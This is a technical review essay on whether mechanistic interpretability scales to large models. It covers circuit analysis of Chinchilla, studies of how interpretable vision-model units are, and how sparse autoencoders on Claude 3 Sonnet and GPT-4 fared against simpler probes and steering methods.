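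The Chinchilla study *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* called the manual work "very labor intensive" and recommended automating as much of it as possible, provided the results stay faithful and complete. In a post with the same title, Nanda described the project as a "many month manual slog", although he was not one of its main contributors. He reported that nothing fundamental had broken at scale, but that the engineering needed to experiment on so large a model had been painful. He guessed that circuits are about this messy at every size. If he is right, Chinchilla's size caused the engineering trouble but not the incomplete explanation. The study cannot settle this because it has no smaller model with the same behaviour for comparison.

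### Whether larger models are harder to read

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared how well people could interpret individual units, such as neurons, in nine image models. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it more.

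People chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model when the examples were photographs, where guessing would give 50%. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. The 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the test images came from the extremes of each unit's range. When the researchers used slightly less extreme images for two of the models, scores fell sharply, and with computer-generated examples they fell almost to chance.

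In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found that the task is flawed because people can pick the right image by working out what the unit does not respond to. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal very little about it. Participants should then have been guessing, but they were right 60.0% of the time for the model ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 had scored slightly higher than ViT-B/32 in the 2023 study, 83% against 80%, but it scores lower when measured from these baselines, at 23 percentage points above against 27.

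Colin and colleagues asked people to click where a learned feature from one of six vision transformers would appear in a new image, or to describe it in words. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, a model trained on labelled images scored 86, while four general-purpose models of about the same size scored between 71 and 80. A model's performance on standard vision tasks did not predict how interpretable it was, though six models are too few to rule out a connection. Features were easier to understand when their activity was concentrated in a small part of the image. Since five of the six models are about the same size, the experiment mainly compares kinds of training.

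*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) tests the effect of size more directly in language models. It covers three sizes each of two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, and counts how many heads a researcher must ablate, starting with the most important, to remove 80% of a model's performance on a task. The tasks are completing the indirect-object sentences, continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens, and recalling facts that every model in the family knew.

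| Model | Indirect object | Repeated sequence | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 5 | No working circuit | 135 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The gap between the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families is much larger than any consistent effect of size. Venkatesh attributes it to the design of the attention heads. Each head in Pythia computes its own keys and values, whereas groups of heads in Qwen2.5 share them. Developers adopted this arrangement, called grouped-query attention, because it makes models cheaper to run. If Venkatesh is right, it also concentrates circuits in fewer places, and many large models may be easier to study than people assume.

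That conclusion needs more evidence. Disabling one shared set of values in Qwen2.5 disrupts every head that uses it, which in the 1.5-billion-parameter model means half the heads in a layer. One ablation there removes much more than one in Pythia. In the two larger Qwen models, the decisive head for both names and facts was in the first layer, so the ablation may have damaged basic text processing that both tasks depend on. The families also differ in their training data and methods, and Venkatesh acknowledges that only matched models, trained with and without sharing, could isolate the cause. The results are also inconsistent. The number of ablations for facts in the smallest Qwen model is eight in the text but one in the results table. When each Pythia model was tested on all the facts it knew, the largest needed only four ablations and the middle one needed 36, which reverses the order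 in the table above.

The number of heads whose removal breaks a behaviour is also a poor guide to how much work it takes to explain that behaviour, since one head can be as hard to understand as the Correct Letter heads were. These experiments do cast doubt on the assumption that each part or circuit gets steadily harder to understand as models grow. But the number of parts still grows, and that alone makes analysis expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that rating all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

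### Who appeals to Sutton

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, names Sutton and lists the bitter lesson among several objections that interpretability researchers hear. In the version he reports, the objection is to using interpretability to improve models, because the resulting improvements will eventually lose out if they involve tailoring a system with human knowledge.

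Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, disputes the claim that studying a model never leads to methods that scale. His example is how a transformer keeps track of word order. Early models used absolute positional encodings, which give each position in the text its own marker. By studying transformers and the representations they learn, researchers identified the limits of this scheme and developed others, which helped make today's very long inputs possible. Potts argues that scaling up the old scheme would not have been enough. His example is a good answer to that claim but not to the complaint about labour, because he counts this work as interpretability only in a broad sense, and it did not depend on tracing thousands of circuits by hand.

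Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that its own programme fits Sutton's bitter lesson. Its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using interpretability to control what a model learns during training. If the training text contains maths problems solved in pirate slang, for example, ordinary training teaches the model both the maths and the slang. Goodfire wants to split each update to the model into parts with readable labels, so that a person or another model can keep the maths and reject the slang. It denies that this means building human rules into the network, and says that the approach puts more computation into training itself and is on "the right side of the Bitter Lesson". The company has an interest in saying so, and it concedes that its current techniques mostly shape relatively simple behaviours. Similarly, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's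 *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes training models to explain other models as the approach "most aligned with the bitter lesson".

Both Goodfire and Steinhardt use the bitter lesson to argue for a particular kind of interpretability. The best-known attacks on the field make different arguments. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) never mention Sutton in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay published by AI Frontiers. They compare large models to the weather or the brain, whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking each molecule, and on this view researchers shouldn't expect to explain a model by tracing its neurons.

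Hendrycks and Hiscott's most specific argument is about compression. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model should have been able to do the same job. A short explanation must therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the Chinchilla study as an example, since the analysis took months and the components did worse after a slight change of format. This is a little unfair to the study, because changes to the punctuation and the opening sentence did no harm. But the test with random letters does support their argument, because the explanation failed on cases unlike the ones it was based on.

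The compression argument is strongest against explaining a whole model at once. A short account of one behaviour can be accurate without replacing the model, just as a doctor can explain how the heart pumps blood without explaining the whole body. Potts, answering a similar objection, also points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things. The comparison is limited, since people design the training process but not the program it produces.

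If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, automating circuit analysis would not make it work, because a faster search still cannot find simple mechanisms that do not exist. They recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering that they have used in their own work. They would agree with the bitter-lesson critics that manual analysis deserves less effort, but would reject much of what those critics propose instead.

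Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argues that whatever someone hopes to achieve with interpretability, there is probably a better way to achieve it without. For detecting deception, Segerie expects ordinary prompting to find more than circuit analysis would. One of Segerie's main targets is enumerative safety, the idea of listing all of a model's features and checking for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns could belong to a dangerous system or to one that merely recognises guns, so a feature isn't dangerous by itself. Segerie also asks whether a finished reverse-engineering project would produce annotated code, a plain-language description or a circuit diagram, and whether it would explain each word or each paragraph. Faster analysis would not answer these questions, and people with a complete list of features would still have to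 decide which combinations were dangerous.

### Whether researchers' hours are the limit

The second premise assumes that people must repeat the work for every large model. Nanda drew nearly the opposite lesson from Chinchilla. If circuits are similarly messy at all sizes, researchers can learn how they work from small models, where experiments run much faster, and try to automate the search for them. This approach depends on findings carrying over from one model to another. Venkatesh found heads that continue repeated sequences in five of the six language models, which is encouraging. Wang and colleagues' first look at GPT-2 medium was less encouraging. Researchers also could not have learned how a model picks the right letter by studying the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla, because that model couldn't do the task.

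Researchers also might not need to explain the whole system. Segerie, though critical, sees some promise in a proposal to find the part of a system that represents its goal and change it, which would not require understanding the rest. But it is hard to identify that part without first examining the others.

AI agents can already carry out interpretability experiments, so people do not have to do all the work themselves. Tan (2025) argued in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing the agents' work and deciding whether to trust it. If so, agents would reduce the shortage of labour but not end it.

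Larger models offset some of the benefit of cheaper computation, because each run takes more computation and a search like ACDC also needs more runs. According to *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), ACDC could not handle models with a billion parameters. Attribution patching and direct logit attribution need much less computation, but attribution patching is approximate and direct logit attribution misses indirect effects. Sutton's argument applies only if the computing power available for interpretability grows faster than the amount the experiments require.

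### The lack of an agreed score

The third premise, that computation can produce explanations, depends on having a score to optimise. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was "no clear gold standard yet" for assessing interpretability. Improving one common measure can also worsen another. Potts's *Methodological disaster zone* points out that forcing a sparse autoencoder to use fewer features at a time makes the features look more interpretable but the result less faithful to the original model.

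One attempt to solve this problem has been fairly successful on its own terms. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the people in the image-choosing task with a program. For each of the two new images, the program measures how similar it looks to the strongly activating examples and subtracts its similarity to the weakly activating ones. Call the result Δ₊ for the image that really does activate the unit more and Δ₋ for the other. The program's probability of choosing correctly is

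p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α sets how confident the program is for a given difference. If the two images are equally similar to the examples, p is 0.5. A unit's score is the average over 20 such choices.

The researchers set α using a small share of the human ratings. The program's scores then correlated with the remaining ratings at 0.80 for individual units and 0.98 for whole models. The program also correctly predicted which untested units people would find easiest and hardest. The researchers used it to score more than 70 million units in 835 models. Human ratings of that many units would have cost about $250 million at the rate estimated for GoogLeNet. With the larger sample, they found that image models that classify more accurately tend to have less interpretable units, which had not been clear from nine models.

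Here computation did replace human labour, as the critics say it should. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel suggest going further and training networks to score well, since "what we can measure at scale, we can optimize". But the program imitates people doing a task, and Colin and colleagues later found that people could partly solve that task by elimination. A network trained to maximise the score might therefore learn units that are easy to rule out rather than easy to understand. The score also covers one unit at a time, so it could not show whether the Correct Letter heads follow a list or recognise particular letters.

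Geng and colleagues' comparisons of faithfulness scores showed that circuit searches face the same difficulty. The searches also rely on manual analysis for their test cases. If everyone stopped tracing circuits by hand, developers would lose their main source of new test cases, and the existing ones come from small models.

Goodfire's answer is to judge interpretability by its results. The essay argues that most existing benchmarks measure stand-ins with no clear connection to outcomes that matter. If researchers use their tools to remove a habit such as pirate slang from a model during training, they can check whether the habit has gone. A score based on such checks would give search and learning methods a definite target, but it would measure control over the model, because an intervention can remove the habit even if the feature's label is wrong.

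## Sparse autoencoders scaled up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of candidate features from a model's activations, so researchers don't have to specify in advance what to look for. The list can be as long as the computing budget allows. Within about a year, researchers scaled the method from a one-layer model to two commercial models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.

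### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the superposition hypothesis is right, each activation is roughly a weighted sum of a few feature directions from a very large set. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to estimate these directions and their strengths in each activation. It is a small neural network with one hidden layer, trained while the language model stays fixed. The hidden layer usually has far more units than the activation has dimensions, and each unit is a candidate feature.

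Write x for the activation. The encoder works out how strongly each feature i is present:

f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the feature directions d_i in those strengths:

x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i

Training adjusts the weights, directions and biases to minimise this loss, averaged over a great many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the strengths to zero. A person chooses the number λ, which sets the weight of the penalty. The directions all have length one here, because otherwise tiny strengths paired with very long directions could make the penalty small.

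Suppose an autoencoder has learned the three directions used earlier to explain superposition: tax (1, 0), tennis (−0.5, 0.87) and opera (−0.5, −0.87). Its encoder uses the same vectors, each b_i is −0.2, b is zero and λ is 0.4. A text about tax produces the activation (2, 0.2).

1. The dot products with the three directions are 2, −0.83 and −1.17. Adding −0.2 gives 1.8, −1.03 and −1.37, and ReLU turns these into 1.8, 0 and 0.
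2. The decoder rebuilds the activation as 1.8 × (1, 0) = (1.8, 0).
3. The reconstruction error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 and the penalty is 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72, so the loss is 0.80.

One feature accounts for nearly all of the activation, but its strength is too low. A strength of 2 would halve the reconstruction error to 0.04 but raise the penalty to 0.80, for a total of 0.84. The autoencoder therefore achieves a lower total when the feature's strength is too low, a fault known as shrinkage.

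Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid shrinkage by dropping the penalty. Their top-k autoencoder keeps the k largest strengths, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. With k = 1 and no biases, the tax feature in the example keeps its full strength of 2 and the loss is 0.04. The researcher sets the number of active features directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. But every token must use exactly k features, no matter how simple or complicated the text is. JumpReLU, a variant that Google DeepMind (2024) adopted, sets every strength below a threshold to zero and leaves the others as they are, so the number of active features can vary from token to token.

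### Small models in 2023

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) began with a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, about the simplest language model that they did not understand. They collected 8 billion activations from its MLP layer and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on them. In the 4,096-feature dictionary that they studied most closely, one feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate this feature. A researcher looking at single neurons would have missed it, because the neuron that matches it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

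Bricken and colleagues used steering to test whether the features affect the model's output. They prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10, held a feature at its highest observed value, and let the model continue. The text matched their interpretation of the feature. They also trained a dictionary on a copy of the model with randomly shuffled weights. They could make little sense of the resulting features, except those for single tokens. This suggests that the original features reflect something the model had learned.

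Replacing the layer's activations with the reconstruction from the 4,096 features kept 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and the largest dictionary kept 94.5%. The team found no single metric for judging a dictionary's quality, and relied partly on looking through features to see whether they made sense. They also estimated that a dictionary for one 10,000-neuron layer of a larger model, with a hundred features per neuron, would need about 20 billion parameters.

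Working in parallel, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained autoencoders on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. In one test, which reused the indirect-object task, they changed "Bob" to "Vanessa" in a sentence about Alice and Bob, then patched features from the new sentence into the old one in an order chosen by ACDC. About 7 million activations were enough to train a dictionary of features for this test. Patching these features changed the prediction with fewer edits than patching principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. However, sparser dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately, so they could not bring the prediction as close to the target. The features' advantage in interpretability also shrank in later layers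 and almost disappeared in the last.

In *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, Anthropic took the results as a sign that the next main obstacle was "engineering rather than science".

### Claude 3 Sonnet

Eight months after the one-layer study, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. The researchers trained the autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the network, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The residual stream is also smaller than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute. The training data resembled Sonnet's own but included no images and no conversations in Sonnet's chat format.

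The team used scaling laws to plan its training runs, as language model developers do. It trained many smaller autoencoders with different numbers of features and training steps, and recorded the lowest loss for each amount of compute. This loss fell roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute reduced it by about the same proportion. The best number of features and the best number of training steps also followed power laws, with the number of features growing somewhat faster. The team used these curves to choose how long to train its largest autoencoder.

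In all three dictionaries, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features were dead, meaning they did not activate once in 10 million tokens.

| Features in dictionary | Dead | Live features | Features covering "San Francisco" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
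| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

A feature in the largest dictionary responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

A more informative feature responds to errors in code, including misspelled variable names, division by zero and invalid inputs, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. Forcing this feature up made Sonnet invent an error message for correct code. Forcing it far below zero made Sonnet give the output of faulty code as if the fault weren't there. Another feature responds to functions that add numbers, including those that do so by calling another function. Forcing it on made Sonnet answer 3 for a function that multiplied 1 by 2.

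These strengths lie well outside the normal range, so the tests show what a direction can do to the output but not how much it usually matters. The researchers also removed features that were active at their ordinary strengths. In the prompt "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", the two features that most favored "sad" over "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. This result is better evidence that Sonnet normally uses these features.

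### GPT-4

About two weeks later, Gao and colleagues reported a top-k autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. They trained it on residual stream activations from five-sixths of the way through the network, using 40 billion tokens of text in passages of only 64 tokens. They also fixed most of the problem with dead features by starting each feature's encoder and decoder weights in the same direction and adding a second loss that trains dead features to account for whatever the live ones miss. Without such measures, up to 90% of features died in their tests, compared with 7% in the GPT-4 autoencoder.

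Their scaling law for GPT-4 was

E = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

where C is the compute spent on the autoencoder, as a fraction of what GPT-4's own training took. E is the reconstruction error, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average activation. Ten times more compute shrinks the second term by about 18%, and halving it takes nearly 4,000 times more. The first term does not shrink at all. If the formula held far beyond the range they tested, an autoencoder that cost as much to train as GPT-4 would still have an error of 0.146. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of what remains could be noise, or structure that a list of features cannot capture.

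Error also falls as more features are active at a time. A second formula, fitted to autoencoders trained until they stopped improving, gives an error of about 0.45 for a dictionary of 65,536 features with 32 active, and 0.33 with 256 active. But with more features active, a person has more to read at every token.

In a series of models built like GPT-4, autoencoders for larger models also needed more features to reach a given error, and their error fell more slowly as features were added. Describing a larger model equally well therefore takes more compute.

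To measure the effect of the remaining error, Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the real activations. It predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on the more usual measure, which compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from setting the activations to zero. Both figures describe the same drop in accuracy, but the second looks much better because zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions, so almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Bricken and colleagues' figures of 79% and 94.5% use a similar baseline, though deleting one MLP layer does less damage than zeroing the residual stream.

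Gao and colleagues did their steering on GPT-2 small, where suppressing a profanity feature made the model swear much less. In GPT-4, they found features for concepts as technical as algebraic rings, but conceded that many randomly sampled features still responded to text with no single clear theme.

### Missing concepts

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name streets in many of them. Yet in their largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. They similarly found features for common chemical elements but not rare ones.

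The team measured this for elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had an even chance of getting its own feature when it appeared in the training text slightly less often than once per N tokens, where N is the number of live features. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so its cut-off was around one appearance in 12 million tokens. To capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, a dictionary would need about a billion live features, about 80 times as many. Templeton and colleagues suggest that the training data may have to grow in proportion. Training compute depends on the number of features multiplied by the amount of data, so it would then be nearly 7,000 times larger.

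A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. But someone searching the dictionary for a rare and dangerous concept might not think of the right combination, and Hendrycks and Hiscott objected that short explanations leave out unusual cases.

Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. They wrote that finding them all in every layer with existing methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet had. They concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

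### Split features

As dictionaries grow, broad features also divide into narrower ones, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. Their 512-feature dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, and their 4,096-feature dictionary had three. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third puzzled them until they decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text, a distinction they had not known the model made.

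Other splits look less like discoveries. One of their dictionaries has more than a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. The sparsity penalty may be partly responsible. In the earlier example, an activation that combines tax and tennis is (0.5, 0.87). Rebuilding it exactly takes both features at strength 1, so the penalty is 0.8 when λ is 0.4. If the dictionary has room for a fourth feature pointing straight at (0.5, 0.87), the penalty falls to 0.4. The penalty therefore favors a separate feature for tennis players' taxes, even if the model treats the two subjects separately.

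Bricken and colleagues considered this possibility but thought that many of the splits were real, because the narrower features affect the model differently. Their feature for "the" in mathematical prose makes "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to follow, while the one for machine learning prose makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. They also suggested that some concepts may form a continuous range instead of a set of separate directions, in which case a larger dictionary could keep dividing them indefinitely.

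*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) is more optimistic. It compares a dictionary to a vocabulary for describing daily life. Someone allowed very few words might coin "sidewalktree", then replace it with "sidewalk" and "tree" when allowed more. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, dictionaries approximately recover more of the model's basic features as they grow, in order from most to least common. It also predicts that a large enough dictionary will contain both broad features and their narrower versions. If the theory is right, features that persist from one dictionary size to the next are more likely to be the model's own.

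### Why this looked like Sutton's kind of method

Sparse autoencoders fit Sutton's description well because they rely on learning, improve predictably with compute, and need no theory of what the model contains. Templeton and colleagues point out that most of the work happens only once, during training. Finding the features relevant to a new question then usually takes one or a few prompts, whereas older methods could require a new dataset for each concept.

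They also give an example of human assumptions getting in the way. A network trained on the board game Othello recorded which pieces belonged to the player about to move, but researchers had looked for a record of which squares held black or white pieces. A method that starts without that assumption can't make this mistake, though it can make others. Templeton and colleagues also cite a report by Robert Aizi in which a sparse autoencoder found only 9 of 180 features describing the Othello board.

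Much of the remaining work was engineering. Autoencoders need their training data in random order, and by the time of the one-layer study Anthropic had 100 terabytes of it. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* describes how shuffling the data eventually took days, until the team wrote a better procedure. The post is a recruitment advertisement arguing that the interpretability team needs more engineers.

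People still had to decide what the autoencoder should optimise. Templeton and colleagues chose λ because low loss at that setting tended to go with interpretable features, but they had little confidence that it was the best choice. When Anthropic tried a different form of penalty, its numerical measures improved but the features became harder to interpret. In an extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, a dictionary of unlimited size with one active feature per token could give every possible activation its own entry, which would reconstruct the activations perfectly without explaining them.

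People also chose the number of features and the layer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 overview, stresses that dictionary width is a setting, separate from the unknown number of features in the model. It adds that a low share of dead features shows that the autoencoder uses its dictionary, not that the model uses the same features. Anthropic picked a layer in the middle of Sonnet, and OpenAI picked one near the end of GPT-4. Anthropic's dictionary could not include a concept that Sonnet computes only after that layer.

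The largest remaining job was interpreting the features. Spending one minute on each of the 12 million live features in the largest Sonnet dictionary would take 200,000 hours, or 100 years of full-time work. Templeton and colleagues used Claude to write descriptions and score some of the features, but a person still judged whether each description matched the concept they were looking for. The researchers listed the number of features and circuits as a separate problem, which would remain even if the autoencoders had no technical faults.

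### Dictionaries in 2025 and 2026

After 2024, published work spread to more layers and more models. Training Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a free collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, had used about 15% as much compute as training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the collection to every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. It included transcoders, which imitate what an MLP layer does instead of reconstructing a single activation.

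The dictionaries researchers use day to day are much smaller than the one for Sonnet. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests that most people looking for features linked to a model's behaviour use a dictionary of about 262,000 features, with 30 to 60 active at a time. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a dictionary of 65,536 features for its experiments on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with about 9 billion parameters. That dictionary was trained on one layer's activations over a billion tokens. AI companies may have trained far larger dictionaries without publishing them.

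## How sparse autoencoders did against simpler methods

By early 2025 researchers could train very large dictionaries of features, but they couldn't check them against the concepts a language model uses because nobody had a list of those concepts. Several groups therefore tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on ordinary tasks and compared them with simpler methods. The simpler method performed better in most of these comparisons.

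### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which had released the Gemma Scope dictionaries, reported an attempt to detect prompts in which a user asks for help with something harmful. The standard tool for this is a linear probe. A researcher collects activations from harmful and harmless prompts and trains a simple classifier on them:

p = σ(w · x + b)

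Here x is the activation, p is the estimated probability that the prompt is harmful, and w and b are learned in training. An SAE probe has the same form, but it uses the strengths of a few features in place of x. Those strengths are calculated from x, so the SAE probe has no extra information. The team hoped it would work better on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary probe can learn to rely on incidental patterns in the training data, such as punctuation, but a probe restricted to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to do so.

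The researchers took activations from one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model and trained on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's refusals. Some of the harmless ones quoted a harmful request but only asked how many words it contained. Another 3,850 prompts came from other collections and used different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

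The team scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. About 20 features together could fit it, and they did nearly perfectly on new prompts of the familiar kind but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

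Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. It scored about 0.002 lower than the original probe on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, so the reconstruction had lost information the probe needed.

The SAEs did help the team clean its data. One of the features that best separated the two training collections seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this difference and others like it, which presumably improved the linear probe too, so the comparison understates what the SAEs contributed.

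Smith and colleagues suggested several explanations for the result. Harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts, the dictionary may lack some of the relevant ones, or it may represent accidental patterns as clearly as meaningful ones. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected that even a perfect SAE might have lost. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which isn't a claim about SAEs. His objection is fair for the sparse probes, but it doesn't explain the result with the reconstructions, where the probe could use everything the SAE had kept.

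### Another 113 classification tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. For each task, they trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, along with SAE probes that used 16 or 128 features.

The study tested whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to a set of ordinary classifiers improves results. For each task, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. When training data was plentiful, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

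The researchers then made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, making one class as rare as 5%, or flipping up to half the labels at random. They also tested eight tasks on data that differed from the training data. On average, the SAE probes gave no advantage in any of these conditions.

In one task the probe had to recognise the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 when the researchers translated them into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its automatically written description was "mentions of living rooms", which is broader than what the feature detected.

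Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a dataset about biology. Its probes used each feature's highest value in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had read only the last token. When they copied Anthropic's approach, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the ordinary probes a way to learn which tokens to read, and the share fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by the same team, describes a pattern in which SAEs looked promising until the researchers built a stronger baseline.

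The result most favourable to SAEs came from a standard dataset with wrong labels. One SAE feature appeared to detect ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences it flagged were ungrammatical even though the dataset labelled them grammatical. In a sample of the dataset, 25% of the labels were wrong according to a majority vote of three language models. Logistic regression exposed the same problem, but the single feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

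### AxBench: steering and detection

Classification tests whether a feature correlates with a concept. Steering tests whether the feature can produce the concept in the model's output, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature did in Claude 3 Sonnet. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen methods on both tasks, using 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the published labels of Gemma Scope features, so each supposedly had its own SAE feature.

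The simplest rival to SAEs was difference-in-means. With x as the activation, it calculates

d = (average x with the concept) − (average x without it)

The method detects the concept in a new text by taking the dot product of x and d, and steers the model by adding a multiple of d to x. Wu and colleagues used 144 example texts per concept, which a language model wrote for less than a cent in total.

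Another language model graded each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer with a zero on any of them scores zero overall. An answer with grades of 1, 2 and 2 scores 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
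|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the example texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Choosing an SAE feature by its published label worked badly for detecting concepts. Using the example texts to choose the feature raised the score to 0.917, about the same as a classifier that counts words, but did not improve steering. Prompting was by far the best way to steer, though the model's developers had trained it to follow prompts. SAEs steered better than linear probes, even though the probes were among the best detectors, so a direction that detects a concept well can still be poor at steering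 the model toward it.

Wu and colleagues attributed at least part of the SAEs' poor performance to the labels, which a language model had written and which often described single words instead of broader ideas. Kantamneni and colleagues found a bad label in their own experiments, where a feature that identified Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989 was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

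Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this explanation by relabelling features with the topic tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it tended to be active in posts with that tag. On several of the forums they used, the relabelled features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. They still did worse than prompting.

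The labels were clearly part of the problem, but the new test was easier. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only each forum's 50 best matches between features and tags, whereas AxBench had started from a sample of existing labels. The improvement also depended on human-written tags.

### Whether the features belong to the model

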